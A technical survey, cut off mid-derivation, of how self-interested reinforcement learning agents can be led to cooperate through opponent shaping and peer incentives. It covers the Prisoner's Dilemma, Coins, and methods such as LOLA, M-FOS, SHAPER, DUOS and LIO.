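# Cooperation from self-interested learning agents through reciprocal reward influence

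## Why self-interested learning agents drift into mutual defection

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, which may have different goals, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Two driverless cars at a merge, or a buying and a selling program in a negotiation, each learn to raise their own score, and what one does affects the score the other can get. In many such settings both would score higher if both showed some restraint, but programs that learn only from their own scores usually don't learn to do this. One line of research tries to change that without giving the programs a shared goal, by using the influence each already has over what the other learns.

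An agent is a program that observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A Q-value is the return the agent can expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. Many agents learn by policy gradient. For each of the policy's adjustable numbers, called parameters, the learning algorithm estimates whether a small increase would raise or lower the expected return. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the expected return.

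"Co-player" here means the other learning agent in a game. Much of the literature uses "opponent", even for games where both sides could gain.

### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). The payoffs below come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The agent's reward comes first in each cell.

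| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each agent receives −2 if both defect. Cooperating always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2.

A naive learner is an agent that improves its own reward while treating the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two policies and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the agent's expected return. The naive learner repeats the step

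θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is a small step size and θ₂ stays constant in the calculation. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns 2p − 3 on average and defecting earns 2p − 2. The difference is 1 at every value of p, so every step makes the agent less likely to cooperate. The co-player's update does the same. Each agent's update includes the cost of 1 and leaves out the gift of 2, and the pair slides from wherever it began to −2 each.

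Game theory also predicts mutual defection for a single round. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

### Repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium

Playing again and again changes the incentives, provided nobody knows which round is the last. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* gives the standard result: with a known number of rounds mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and cooperative solutions become feasible once players cannot anticipate how long the game will last. (With a known end, nothing follows the last round, so both defect there. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

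The classic cooperative strategy is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, then copies its co-player's previous move. An agent facing tit-for-tat is always about to meet either cooperation or defection, so there are only three patterns of reply to compare.

| Reply to tit-for-tat | Rewards by round | Return | Return at γ = 0.96 |
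|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1, −1, −1, … | −1/(1 − γ) | −25 |
| Always defect | 0, −2, −2, … | −2γ/(1 − γ) | −48 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 0, −3, 0, −3, … | −3γ/(1 − γ²) | −36.7 |

Cooperation beats permanent defection when 2γ > 1, and it beats alternation when 3γ > 1 + γ. Both conditions simplify to γ > 1/2, so an agent that values the next round's reward more than half as much as this round's should cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent.

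Two tit-for-tat players are then in a Nash equilibrium at −1 each, and Foerster and colleagues list it as one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) disagree in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, arguing that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But unless someone defects by mistake, always cooperating earns the same against tit-for-tat as playing tit-for-tat does, so neither player gains by switching. Their objection does hold after a mistaken defection, because the other player then does better to forgive (again when γ > 1/2), while tit-for-tat retaliates.

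Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. By the folk theorem, the game has infinitely many equilibria, so the outcome for learning agents depends on which one they reach.

### Why naive learners miss it

Tit-for-tat is an extreme case of a co-player whose behaviour depends on the agent's. Take a milder one, which cooperates with probability c after the agent has cooperated and with probability d after the agent has defected. One more act of cooperation costs the agent 1 now. It also raises the chance of cooperation from the co-player in the next round by c − d, which is worth 2γ(c − d) at present. So cooperating pays only if

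2γ(c − d) > 1.

For tit-for-tat, c − d = 1, which gives the same threshold of 1/2. At γ = 0.96, the co-player must be at least 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Untrained policies rarely meet this condition: if c and d are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, about one co-player in nine meets it, and both agents do in roughly one pair out of 76.

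Clearing this threshold still does not teach a learner tit-for-tat, because the balance of cost and benefit has the same sign whatever happened in the previous round. Against a co-player of this kind, the gradient therefore pushes a naive learner towards always cooperating or always defecting, never towards cooperating selectively. As a learner moves towards unconditional cooperation, it closes the gap between c and d that made cooperation worthwhile for its co-player, which then learns to defect. The benefit of reciprocity comes from its effect on what the co-player learns, and the naive update misses this benefit because it holds the co-player's policy constant.

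This argument is simplified, since a policy can also depend on the agent's own last move. Foerster and colleagues tested the fuller case. They gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so both could play tit-for-tat. They set the discount factor to 0.96, far above the threshold, and computed the gradients exactly, so sampling noise could not affect the results. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 of permanent defection. Learners that estimated their gradients from sampled play also finished at −1.98. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reran the exact-gradient version with the original payoffs and got −1.98 again.

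Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to make cooperation easier. Their agents started each game as if both had just cooperated, the game had only a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the available policies again included tit-for-tat and other strategies that sustain cooperation. They varied the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. Policy-gradient learners cooperated reliably only when that payoff fell below the reward for mutual cooperation, which removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator and therefore the dilemma. They attribute this to the simplicity of constant defection, which gives it a larger "basin of attraction", meaning that more starting points lead to it.

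More capable policies alone do not solve the problem. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) studied agents built on sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game. Agents that trained only against another learner still ended up in mutual defection. Cooperation emerged when agents played half of their games against a varied pool of fixed strategies and were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

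Ordinary Q-learners can be an exception, however. A Q-learner estimates the Q-value of each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two such agents can learn to cooperate even if both start out always defecting. They learn a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates after the two players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. The proof requires explicit conditions and self-play, meaning that the agent trains against a copy of itself. In simulations without self-play, agents still cooperate most of the time, switching among several strategies.

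How far this carries over depends on the rewards. With the payoffs in the first table, a player who defects once against Pavlov gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the following round. Because the later loss counts for slightly less, defecting leaves the player slightly better off, so two Pavlov players are not quite in equilibrium. Naive learners usually drift into defection, but not always.

### Dilemmas that take many steps, and the game of Coins

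Cooperating is a single action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but outside such games it takes a whole course of behaviour. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a definition for this case in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each of two players follows either a cooperative or a defecting policy, and the expected returns are R (both cooperate), P (both defect), T (defecting on a cooperator) and S (cooperating with a defector). The game is a sequential social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have at least one motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

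One of their games, Gathering, shows that the surroundings also affect how agents behave. Two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that knocks the other out for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a knocked-out rival stayed away for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of the environment.

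Most work on reciprocal influence uses a different game, Coins, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gets +1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone.

If each agent takes only its own coins, it earns half a point per coin that appears. If both try to take every coin, each collects half of them, gaining 1/2 point per coin that appears, but loses 2 points on the quarter of coins that are its own and go to the other agent. That loss averages 1/2 point per coin, so the net reward is zero. The text of *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) gives the owner's loss as 1, while its figure gives 2. The value must be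 2, because the text also gives an expected reward of zero for indiscriminate collection. With a loss of 1, each agent would gain a quarter of a point per coin.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish policies on each agent's own reward and cooperative policies on the sum of both agents' rewards. Two cooperative policies playing together scored 68 each, and two selfish ones scored 2 each. When a selfish policy played a cooperative one, the selfish policy scored 109 and the cooperative one scored −56. These scores satisfy every condition above, with both greed and fear present. Selfish training produced agents that took coins of all colours, and Foerster and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their naive learners.

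Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because details of the rules vary. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a 5×5 board and games of about 500 steps. Lee and colleagues used a 3×3 board whose edges wrap around, two coins at a time and episodes of 16 steps.

### Extortion

Tit-for-tat makes cooperation the co-player's best reply and splits the gains evenly. An even split turns out to be optional. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player, by choosing its probabilities of cooperating suitably, can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. In an extortionate strategy the relation has the form found in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*:

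co-player's score = P + s × (extortioner's score − P)

Here P is the payoff for mutual defection and s is a fraction below 1. The co-player's gain over P is only s times the extortioner's gain.

With the payoffs used here, the mutual defection payoff P is −2. If s = 1/2, the extortioner ends up cooperating 80% as often as its co-player, and the co-player's average score is −2 plus 0.6 times its own rate of cooperation. A co-player that wants the highest score should therefore cooperate in every round, which gives it −1.4 and the extortioner −0.8. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the co-player does worse than the −1 it would get with a fair partner. At s = 1 the scores are equal, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies that limiting case with tit-for-tat. Fair reciprocity and extortion therefore belong to the same family of strategies,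 and a learner that follows only its own reward ends up cooperating with either.

### Each agent's actions are part of the other's training signal

A naive learner updates on the rewards it has received, which depend partly on its co-player's actions, so the co-player is in part training it. If an agent answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, its co-player's Q-value for cooperating rises by 2γ relative to its Q-value for defecting. When γ exceeds 1/2, this outweighs the immediate reward of 1 that the co-player gives up by cooperating. The co-player only has to keep learning, and needs neither goodwill nor a theory of the other agent.

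Lee and colleagues measured how strong this influence can be. They trained an agent to maximise its return over a long series of matches in which its co-player, a naive learner, also kept learning. By the end of 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the trained agent in only 16.4%. They then replayed each series with the trained agent using its final policy throughout, and the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation came from the way the agent changed its behaviour as the other learned, not from the final policy alone.

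The name for choosing one's behaviour or updates so as to steer what a co-player learns is opponent shaping. There are three main ways to go about it:

- An agent can predict the co-player's next learning step and choose its own update to bend that step in a useful direction, as in LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues.
- It can pay or fine the co-player directly, through an added channel on top of the game's own rewards.
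- It can repay help and harm with the ordinary actions of the game, which is what the "Reciprocator" agents of Zhou and colleagues do.

Zhou and colleagues object that the first approach needs access to the co-player's parameters or gradients, or at least a good model of them, and that the second needs extra actions that most environments lack. Repayment in kind needs neither, but it is limited to the help and harm the game allows at a given moment.

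### What "stable" can mean

Papers in this field often call cooperation stable, and they mean at least four different things by it.

Cooperation can be stable under training, meaning that learners that reach it keep cooperating as they continue to learn. A natural way to test this is to start with learners that already cooperate. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports such a test, using policies that initially cooperated about 95% of the time in reply to cooperation and 5% in reply to defection. Naive pairs and pairs that shape each other both cooperated at high rates early on, so a short run would not have distinguished the two. Both also became more forgiving of defection than the policy they were meant to stay close to, which weakens the co-player's reason to cooperate.

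A learner can also resist exploitation, meaning that a cleverer co-player cannot take advantage of it. The naive learner that cooperated 92.9% of the time with a partner that cooperated 16.4% of the time does not resist exploitation, even if its own behaviour looks steady.

Tit-for-tat is sensitive to noise and to changes in the rewards. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting on each other, averaging −1.5 per round, until another accident happens to end the cycle. After the same accident, two Pavlov players would both defect once and then return to cooperation. Raising the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 0 to 0.5 increases the discount factor that tit-for-tat needs to sustain cooperation from 1/2 to 3/4.

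Finally, a learning rule that does well against a copy of itself may still die out when rules that earn more spread at the expense of those that earn less. In the Coins scores above, a selfish policy earns 109 against an unconditional cooperator, while two cooperators earn 68 each. Against a selfish policy, a cooperator earns −56 and another selfish policy earns 2. A population that copied its better earners would soon have no cooperators left.

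## Steering a co-player by predicting how it will learn

A naive learner misses the value of reciprocity because its update treats the co-player's policy as fixed. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which the agent predicts how the co-player's policy is about to change and includes its own effect on that change in its gradient. Most later work on opponent shaping either fixes problems with LOLA or tries to get the same effect with less knowledge of the co-player.

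### Differentiating through the co-player's next step

Write V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for the co-player's expected return. LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, so its next step will be

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η is the co-player's step size. A LOLA agent tries to raise the return it will get after this step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), instead of its return under the current policies. If the step is small, a linear approximation will do:

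V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The agent then differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the co-player finds profitable depends on how the agent behaves. Substituting the formula for Δθ₂ and differentiating through it gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The term in δ alone is the naive update. In the added term, the second derivative measures how a change in the agent's policy would change the co-player's learning, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent would gain from each change in the co-player's policy. Their product shifts the agent's policy so that the behaviour it wants from the co-player becomes more rewarding to the co-player.

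The gradient ∂V₁/∂θ₂ also depends on θ₁, so the full derivative has another term, which Foerster and colleagues leave out. That term adapts the agent to the co-player's predicted step but does not influence the step. An older method, LookAhead, uses only that term and ends in unconditional defection, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022). To reach cooperation, the agent therefore has to account for its own influence on the co-player's step as well as predict it.

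### Why the extra term leads to tit-for-tat

A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before shows what the term does. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p in every round. The agent cooperates with probability c after the co-player cooperates and with probability d after the co-player defects. With returns measured per round, the co-player's gradient for p is 2γ(c − d) − 1, which is its gain from the agent's response minus its loss from cooperating. Raising c increases this gradient, and raising d decreases it at the same rate.

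The agent, for its part, gains 2 − γ(c − d) from each extra act of cooperation by the co-player: it receives 2 and pays for the additional cooperation it returns. Putting these into the LOLA update and dropping a common factor, the two probabilities move in proportion to

c: 2η(2 − γ(c − d)) − p

d: −2η(2 − γ(c − d)) − (1 − p)

A naive learner has only the −p and −(1 − p) terms, so both c and d fall. In the LOLA update, d falls faster, but c rises if η is large enough. The agent then learns tit-for-tat, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If η is small, the co-player barely responds within LOLA's one-step lookahead, so cooperating loses more reward than it gains and c also falls.

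Results are similar in the full game. When Foerster and colleagues used exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents finished at −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs. In most runs, the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. With gradients estimated from sampled play, they averaged −1.17, and results varied more between runs. Lee and colleagues repeated the exact-gradient experiment in 2026 and got −1.04.

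An agent also has a selfish reason to switch from naive learning to LOLA. Switching raised its reward from −1.99 to −1.28 when the co-player was a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 when the co-player already used LOLA.

### What the prediction costs

The update requires the co-player's parameters, payoffs, learning rule and step size. Few agents outside a laboratory would have all of these. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the agent fits a model of the co-player to the moves it has seen, and uses that model in place of the true parameters. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had the true parameters, and about 60% when they used the fitted model. Picking up coins regardless of colour would give 50%.

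Second derivatives are a further difficulty, because estimates of them from sampled play are very noisy. The sampled experiments used batches of 4,000 games.

Zhao and colleagues found a less obvious problem, which is that LOLA measures steps in parameters, although many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. They gave two neural networks different weights that produced identical policies, applied one LOLA update to each, and got two very different policies. They also re-expressed the five cooperation probabilities of the Prisoner's Dilemma through an invertible change of variables. Every policy was still available, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat. The problem is worse when LOLA uses a fitted model of the co-player, because it can't infer from the co-player's moves which of the equivalent parameter settings the co-player has.

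Zhao and colleagues' fix, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of a step by how much the behaviour changes. Each agent looks for the policy that maximises its return after the co-player's predicted step, minus a penalty for moving far from its current behaviour. It assumes that the co-player updates in the same penalised way. An exact solution would not depend on the choice of parameters, but in practice the agents only approximate it. With recurrent networks that remember the whole game, POLA pairs almost always cooperated, and they defected against a co-player that always defected. LOLA pairs in the same setting often learned to defect permanently. POLA also did better in a Coins game on a 3×3 board, where LOLA agents soon learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues warn that this result is not directly comparable with the original 80%. Each POLA update requires a great deal of simulated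 play.

LOLA's remaining flaw is that each agent treats its co-player as a naive learner, which is false whenever both use LOLA. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, examined the natural fix, in which an agent assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, or that the co-player assumes this of the agent, and so on. If the predicted updates converge as levels are added, their limit is consistent, meaning that each agent's prediction matches what the other does. But they may not converge. In one simple game with a large step size, they roughly double at each level. Willi and colleagues instead trained two neural networks, one for each agent's update, until each network's output was the correct response to the other's.

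Consistency helped less than Willi and colleagues had hoped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a large assumed step size, their agents learned a strategy resembling noisy tit-for-tat and earned close to the best joint score. With a small step size, every method they tested ended in mutual defection, as the simplified case above would suggest. Consistent agents could still push each other away from good outcomes. In the Tandem game each player chooses a number, x or y, and player 1 tries to minimise (x + y)² − 2x while player 2 tries to minimise (x + y)² − 2y. Any pair with x + y = 1 is a stable resting point for naive learners. A LOLA agent raises its own number past that point because its update assumes the other player will lower theirs in response. When both players do this, they end up worse off. Researchers had blamed this "arrogant" behaviour on LOLA's false assumption about the co-player,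 but Willi and colleagues proved that it can persist without that assumption.

LOLA agents succeed in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can still fail to cooperate in other games, such as Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. A driver who goes straight gains if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither does. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this game, while two naive learners averaged about zero. Part of the failure comes from the linear approximation. In experiments by Willi and colleagues, LOLA agents crashed when they used it but swerved, at large step sizes, when they differentiated the exact return after the predicted step.

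### Treating a whole learning run as one game

LOLA looks one step ahead, so it undervalues anything that takes many updates to pay off. Lu and colleagues removed this limit with a method called M-FOS, for Model-Free Opponent Shaping. It turns the co-player's entire learning run into a single long game, the meta-game:

1. The shaping agent and a learning co-player start with fresh policies.
2. They play an episode of the ordinary game.
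3. The co-player updates its policy by its usual rule. The shaping agent's meta-policy, a network that reads both current policies, chooses the agent's policy for the next episode.
4. After 100 such steps the run ends, and the training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the agent's total reward over the whole run.

The meta-policy improves by trial and error, as any reinforcement learner does, but each of its actions is a whole policy, and the co-player's response is a learning step. This method requires neither a formula for the co-player's learning rule nor second derivatives.

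Against a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS earned −0.51 per round and left the learner with −2.14, less than the −2 of mutual defection. No fixed extortionate strategy can force a co-player below −2, because the co-player can always get at least that much by defecting. M-FOS did it by changing its strategy as the learner changed. It played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection, while the learner's gradient steps were too small to keep up.

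M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, whereas Foerster and colleagues had found LOLA hard to exploit. In their test, an agent gained nothing by correctly modelling its co-player as a LOLA agent. But the M-FOS result depended on training with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidate networks. When Lu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy-gradient method) instead, M-FOS and LOLA ended up cooperating, earning about −1.03 and −1.02.

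M-FOS agents can also cooperate with each other. Lu and colleagues trained pairs of them on a schedule that began with naive learners as partners and gradually replaced these with another M-FOS agent. The pairs scored −1.01, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also reports that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when it trains against naive learners and to reciprocate when it trains against itself. The agent maximises its own reward in both cases, but only an M-FOS partner can shape the agent's learning in return.

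Training a shaper this way takes a lot of experience. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the Prisoner's Dilemma result, they trained M-FOS for 1,024 updates, each using 4,096 learning runs of 100 steps. That is about 4.2 million runs to train one shaper for a game with two actions, and every run starts with a newly initialised co-player. A designer can restart simulated learners this often, but nobody can reset someone else's deployed system millions of times. The shaper therefore has to train on simulated co-players, and its success depends on how closely the real co-player resembles them.

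Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified the design in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. M-FOS has one network to play the game and another to direct it, whereas their method, SHAPER, has a single recurrent network. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when the learning run ends, so the network can track both the co-player's recent moves, which tit-for-tat requires, and how the co-player has changed over many updates. The network's parameters change only between runs, and each run starts with a newly drawn co-player.

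Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER in a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation takes many steps. SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive co-player earned 21.5. In the baselines, where both agents were naive learners, neither earned more than 7. SHAPER trained only to increase its own reward, but its co-player still earned about three times as much as the agents in the baselines.

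In Coins, SHAPER exploited the learner, scoring 4.6 to the learner's −3.4. A simpler shaper with no memory did even better, scoring 5.4 to −4.2. Khan and colleagues conclude that simple tricks are enough to shape a learner in Coins, which makes it a poor test of these methods. This matters because Coins is the field's most common test beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma.

SHAPER takes at least as much computation to train as M-FOS. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lee and colleagues trained it for 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidate networks. Each candidate played against 10 learning co-players, which made 10 million learning runs in all. SHAPER's score still fell slightly short of their threshold for a successful reproduction.

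More recently, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, training pairs of small models to play repeated games. The shaping model received the last move and a running count of past outcomes as text, and it updated only after its co-player had updated several times. Two naive models learned mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A shaping model led its naive partner into exploitable play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken, and into better joint outcomes in two games with weaker conflicts of interest.

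### Acting on the co-player's values

Another way to avoid second derivatives is to work with the co-player's values instead of its parameters. A co-player that is learning tends to move towards actions with high Q-values, which depend on how the agent will respond. An agent that can estimate these values can try to raise them for the actions it wants the co-player to take. *LOQA* (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, 2024) and a 2025 successor, Advantage Alignment, both use this approach.

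Advantage Alignment reduces the idea to a correction of the ordinary policy gradient. The advantage of an action is how much better the expected return is after that action than under average behaviour in the same state. A policy-gradient learner makes actions with positive advantage more likely. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the modified advantage, which for two players is

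A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] · A₂(t)

Here A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two players' advantages at step t, the sum runs over all earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the correction. The paper credits Duque and colleagues, who introduced the method, with proving that steering a co-player through its Q-values is equivalent to following this modified gradient.

The sum in brackets is positive when things have recently gone better than average for the agent, and the correction then favours actions that help the co-player. When things have gone worse than average, it favours actions that hurt the co-player. Moves by the co-player that benefit the agent therefore tend to bring the co-player better rewards later, so the Q-values of those moves rise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. Leaving aside later effects, the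 agent favours cooperation once the sum exceeds 1/(2βγ).

This is close to repaying help with help, although the agent may have done well through luck or its own moves. The method also fits into PPO with little change, so it can handle large networks, continuous actions and more than two players.

The evidence that either method reliably produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma has weakened. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the policies that the original papers report. LOQA learned the reported policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment did so in none of six runs.

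LOQA's failure is stronger evidence than Advantage Alignment's, because Lee and colleagues could use LOQA's original code. Advantage Alignment has no released code for this experiment and its paper does not list the payoffs, so they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs, with three runs each. Their reconstruction may differ from the original in some way that affects the result. Both failures were in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they don't show how either method would perform in larger environments.

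The older results held up better in the same round of checks. M-FOS earned between −0.47 and −0.48 against a naive learner, close to the published −0.51, and POLA's results with exact gradients matched the published ones. M-FOS's self-play training in Coins was less reliable, reaching its target in only one of three runs.

### A learned update rule

Lee and colleagues ran these checks to find fair baselines for their own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). LOLA's designers derived its update rule by hand, whereas DUOS uses a neural network as the update rule and learns it through training.

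In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a DUOS agent has a small policy network that gives its probability of cooperating in each of five situations: the opening move and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After every 20-round match, the rule network receives a summary of how often each situation arose, how often the co-player cooperated in it, how likely the agent was to cooperate and what reward the agent received. The rule network uses this summary, its memory of earlier matches and the agent's own payoffs to calculate how far to raise or lower each of the five probabilities. It has access to the co-player's moves but not to the co-player's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

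Training used lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. The co-players were copies of the agent (40%), naive learners (40%), and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected (10% each). Lee and colleagues added random noise to the rule's decisions and replayed each starting point four times. They then strengthened decisions that led to higher later rewards than in the other replays. This avoids differentiating through any player's learning. A second stage added co-players trained to exploit the current rule.

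DUOS, the trained agent from the previous section, behaves very differently against a naive learner than against a copy of itself. The naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. DUOS earned 4.39 per round in the last of the 50 matches. The learner averaged 0.90 per round over its whole lifetime, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. It also learned faster than any co-player DUOS had met in training, so DUOS's success did not depend on having trained against learners of the same speed.

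With DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner's cooperation fell to 14.1%, and DUOS's own reward in the last match fell to 1.37. The final policy therefore doesn't make cooperation attractive by itself, though another fixed policy might have. Because the final policy mostly defects, it was unlikely to encourage cooperation, and a control with tit-for-tat or one of DUOS's earlier policies would have been more informative.

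Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from separate training runs did about as well together, so the cooperation does not depend on the two rules being identical. But it owes something to a shared objective. When DUOS played itself in training, Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two rewards, so neither copy could gain in training by taking advantage of the other. In a symmetric game, this average is what one copy can expect to earn if both follow the same rule, which makes it a fair measure of how well the rule does as a whole. DUOS's exploitation of naive learners, by contrast, comes from pure self-interest.

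DUOS came first on average in a tournament that Lee and colleagues held across five games, but it did not shape its co-players in every game. For Coins, the researchers had to train a separate form of the rule, which can shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step but never enlarge it. The trained rule barely changed the step, so DUOS is in effect a naive learner in Coins.

### What each method must know

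The methods differ in when they need information about the co-player. LOLA, POLA, LOQA and Advantage Alignment need it at every update. Once in use, SHAPER and DUOS need only ordinary observation, because they have already trained on a very large number of simulated learners. COLA and M-FOS also need this training, and in small games they need the co-player's policy too. The table follows Lee and colleagues' account for most of the methods.

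| Method | What it must know about the co-player while in use | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters (or a model fitted to its moves), payoffs, learning rule and step size | Nothing |
| POLA | Policy (or a model fitted to its moves), payoffs and learning rule | Nothing, but each update needs much simulated play |
| COLA | Parameters | Both players' payoffs, to train the update networks for that game |
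| M-FOS | Current policy in small games; rewards in Coins | Learning runs with co-players that restart from scratch, millions of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| SHAPER | Nothing beyond what the agent observes in play | Millions of learning runs with co-players that restart from scratch |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Estimates of its Q-values or advantages, and so of its rewards | Nothing |
| DUOS | Its moves | Many learning runs with restarting co-players, whose policies the training algorithm can read |

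## Paying or fining a co-player directly

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far, a co-player loses 1 by cooperating, and the agent gains 2. If the agent could pay the co-player 1.5 each time it cooperates, both would gain 0.5 overall. The game has no move for transferring reward, so several methods add one. Researchers call payments and fines between agents peer incentives.

A LOLA agent also tries to make cooperation worthwhile for its co-player, but it can do so only through its moves in the game, which determine its own score too. An agent with a separate channel for rewards can reward its co-player and still make whichever move is best for itself.

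### How LIO learns what to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others). Each LIO agent has two parts that learn separately. A policy chooses the agent's moves in the game. An incentive function, also a neural network, takes in the agent's observations and the other agents' latest actions, and outputs a payment to each other agent. Payments range from zero to a fixed maximum, so agents cannot fine each other.

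Every LIO agent both gives and receives, but the method is easier to follow with one giver (agent 1) and one recipient (agent 2). Write η₁ for the parameters of the giver's incentive function. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. At each step the recipient gets its game reward r₂ plus the giver's payment x₁.
2. The recipient takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on the total, θ₂′ = θ₂ + β · ∂/∂θ₂ E[Σ γ^t (r₂ + x₁)], where β is its step size.
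3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies, and the giver records its own game return, J₁.
4. The giver adjusts η₁ to raise J₁ − αC. Here C is the discounted sum of the payments it made in the first episode, and α sets how heavily they count.

The payments affect J₁ only through the recipient's new policy, so the chain rule gives

∂J₁/∂η₁ = (∂θ₂′/∂η₁)ᵀ · ∂J₁/∂θ₂′

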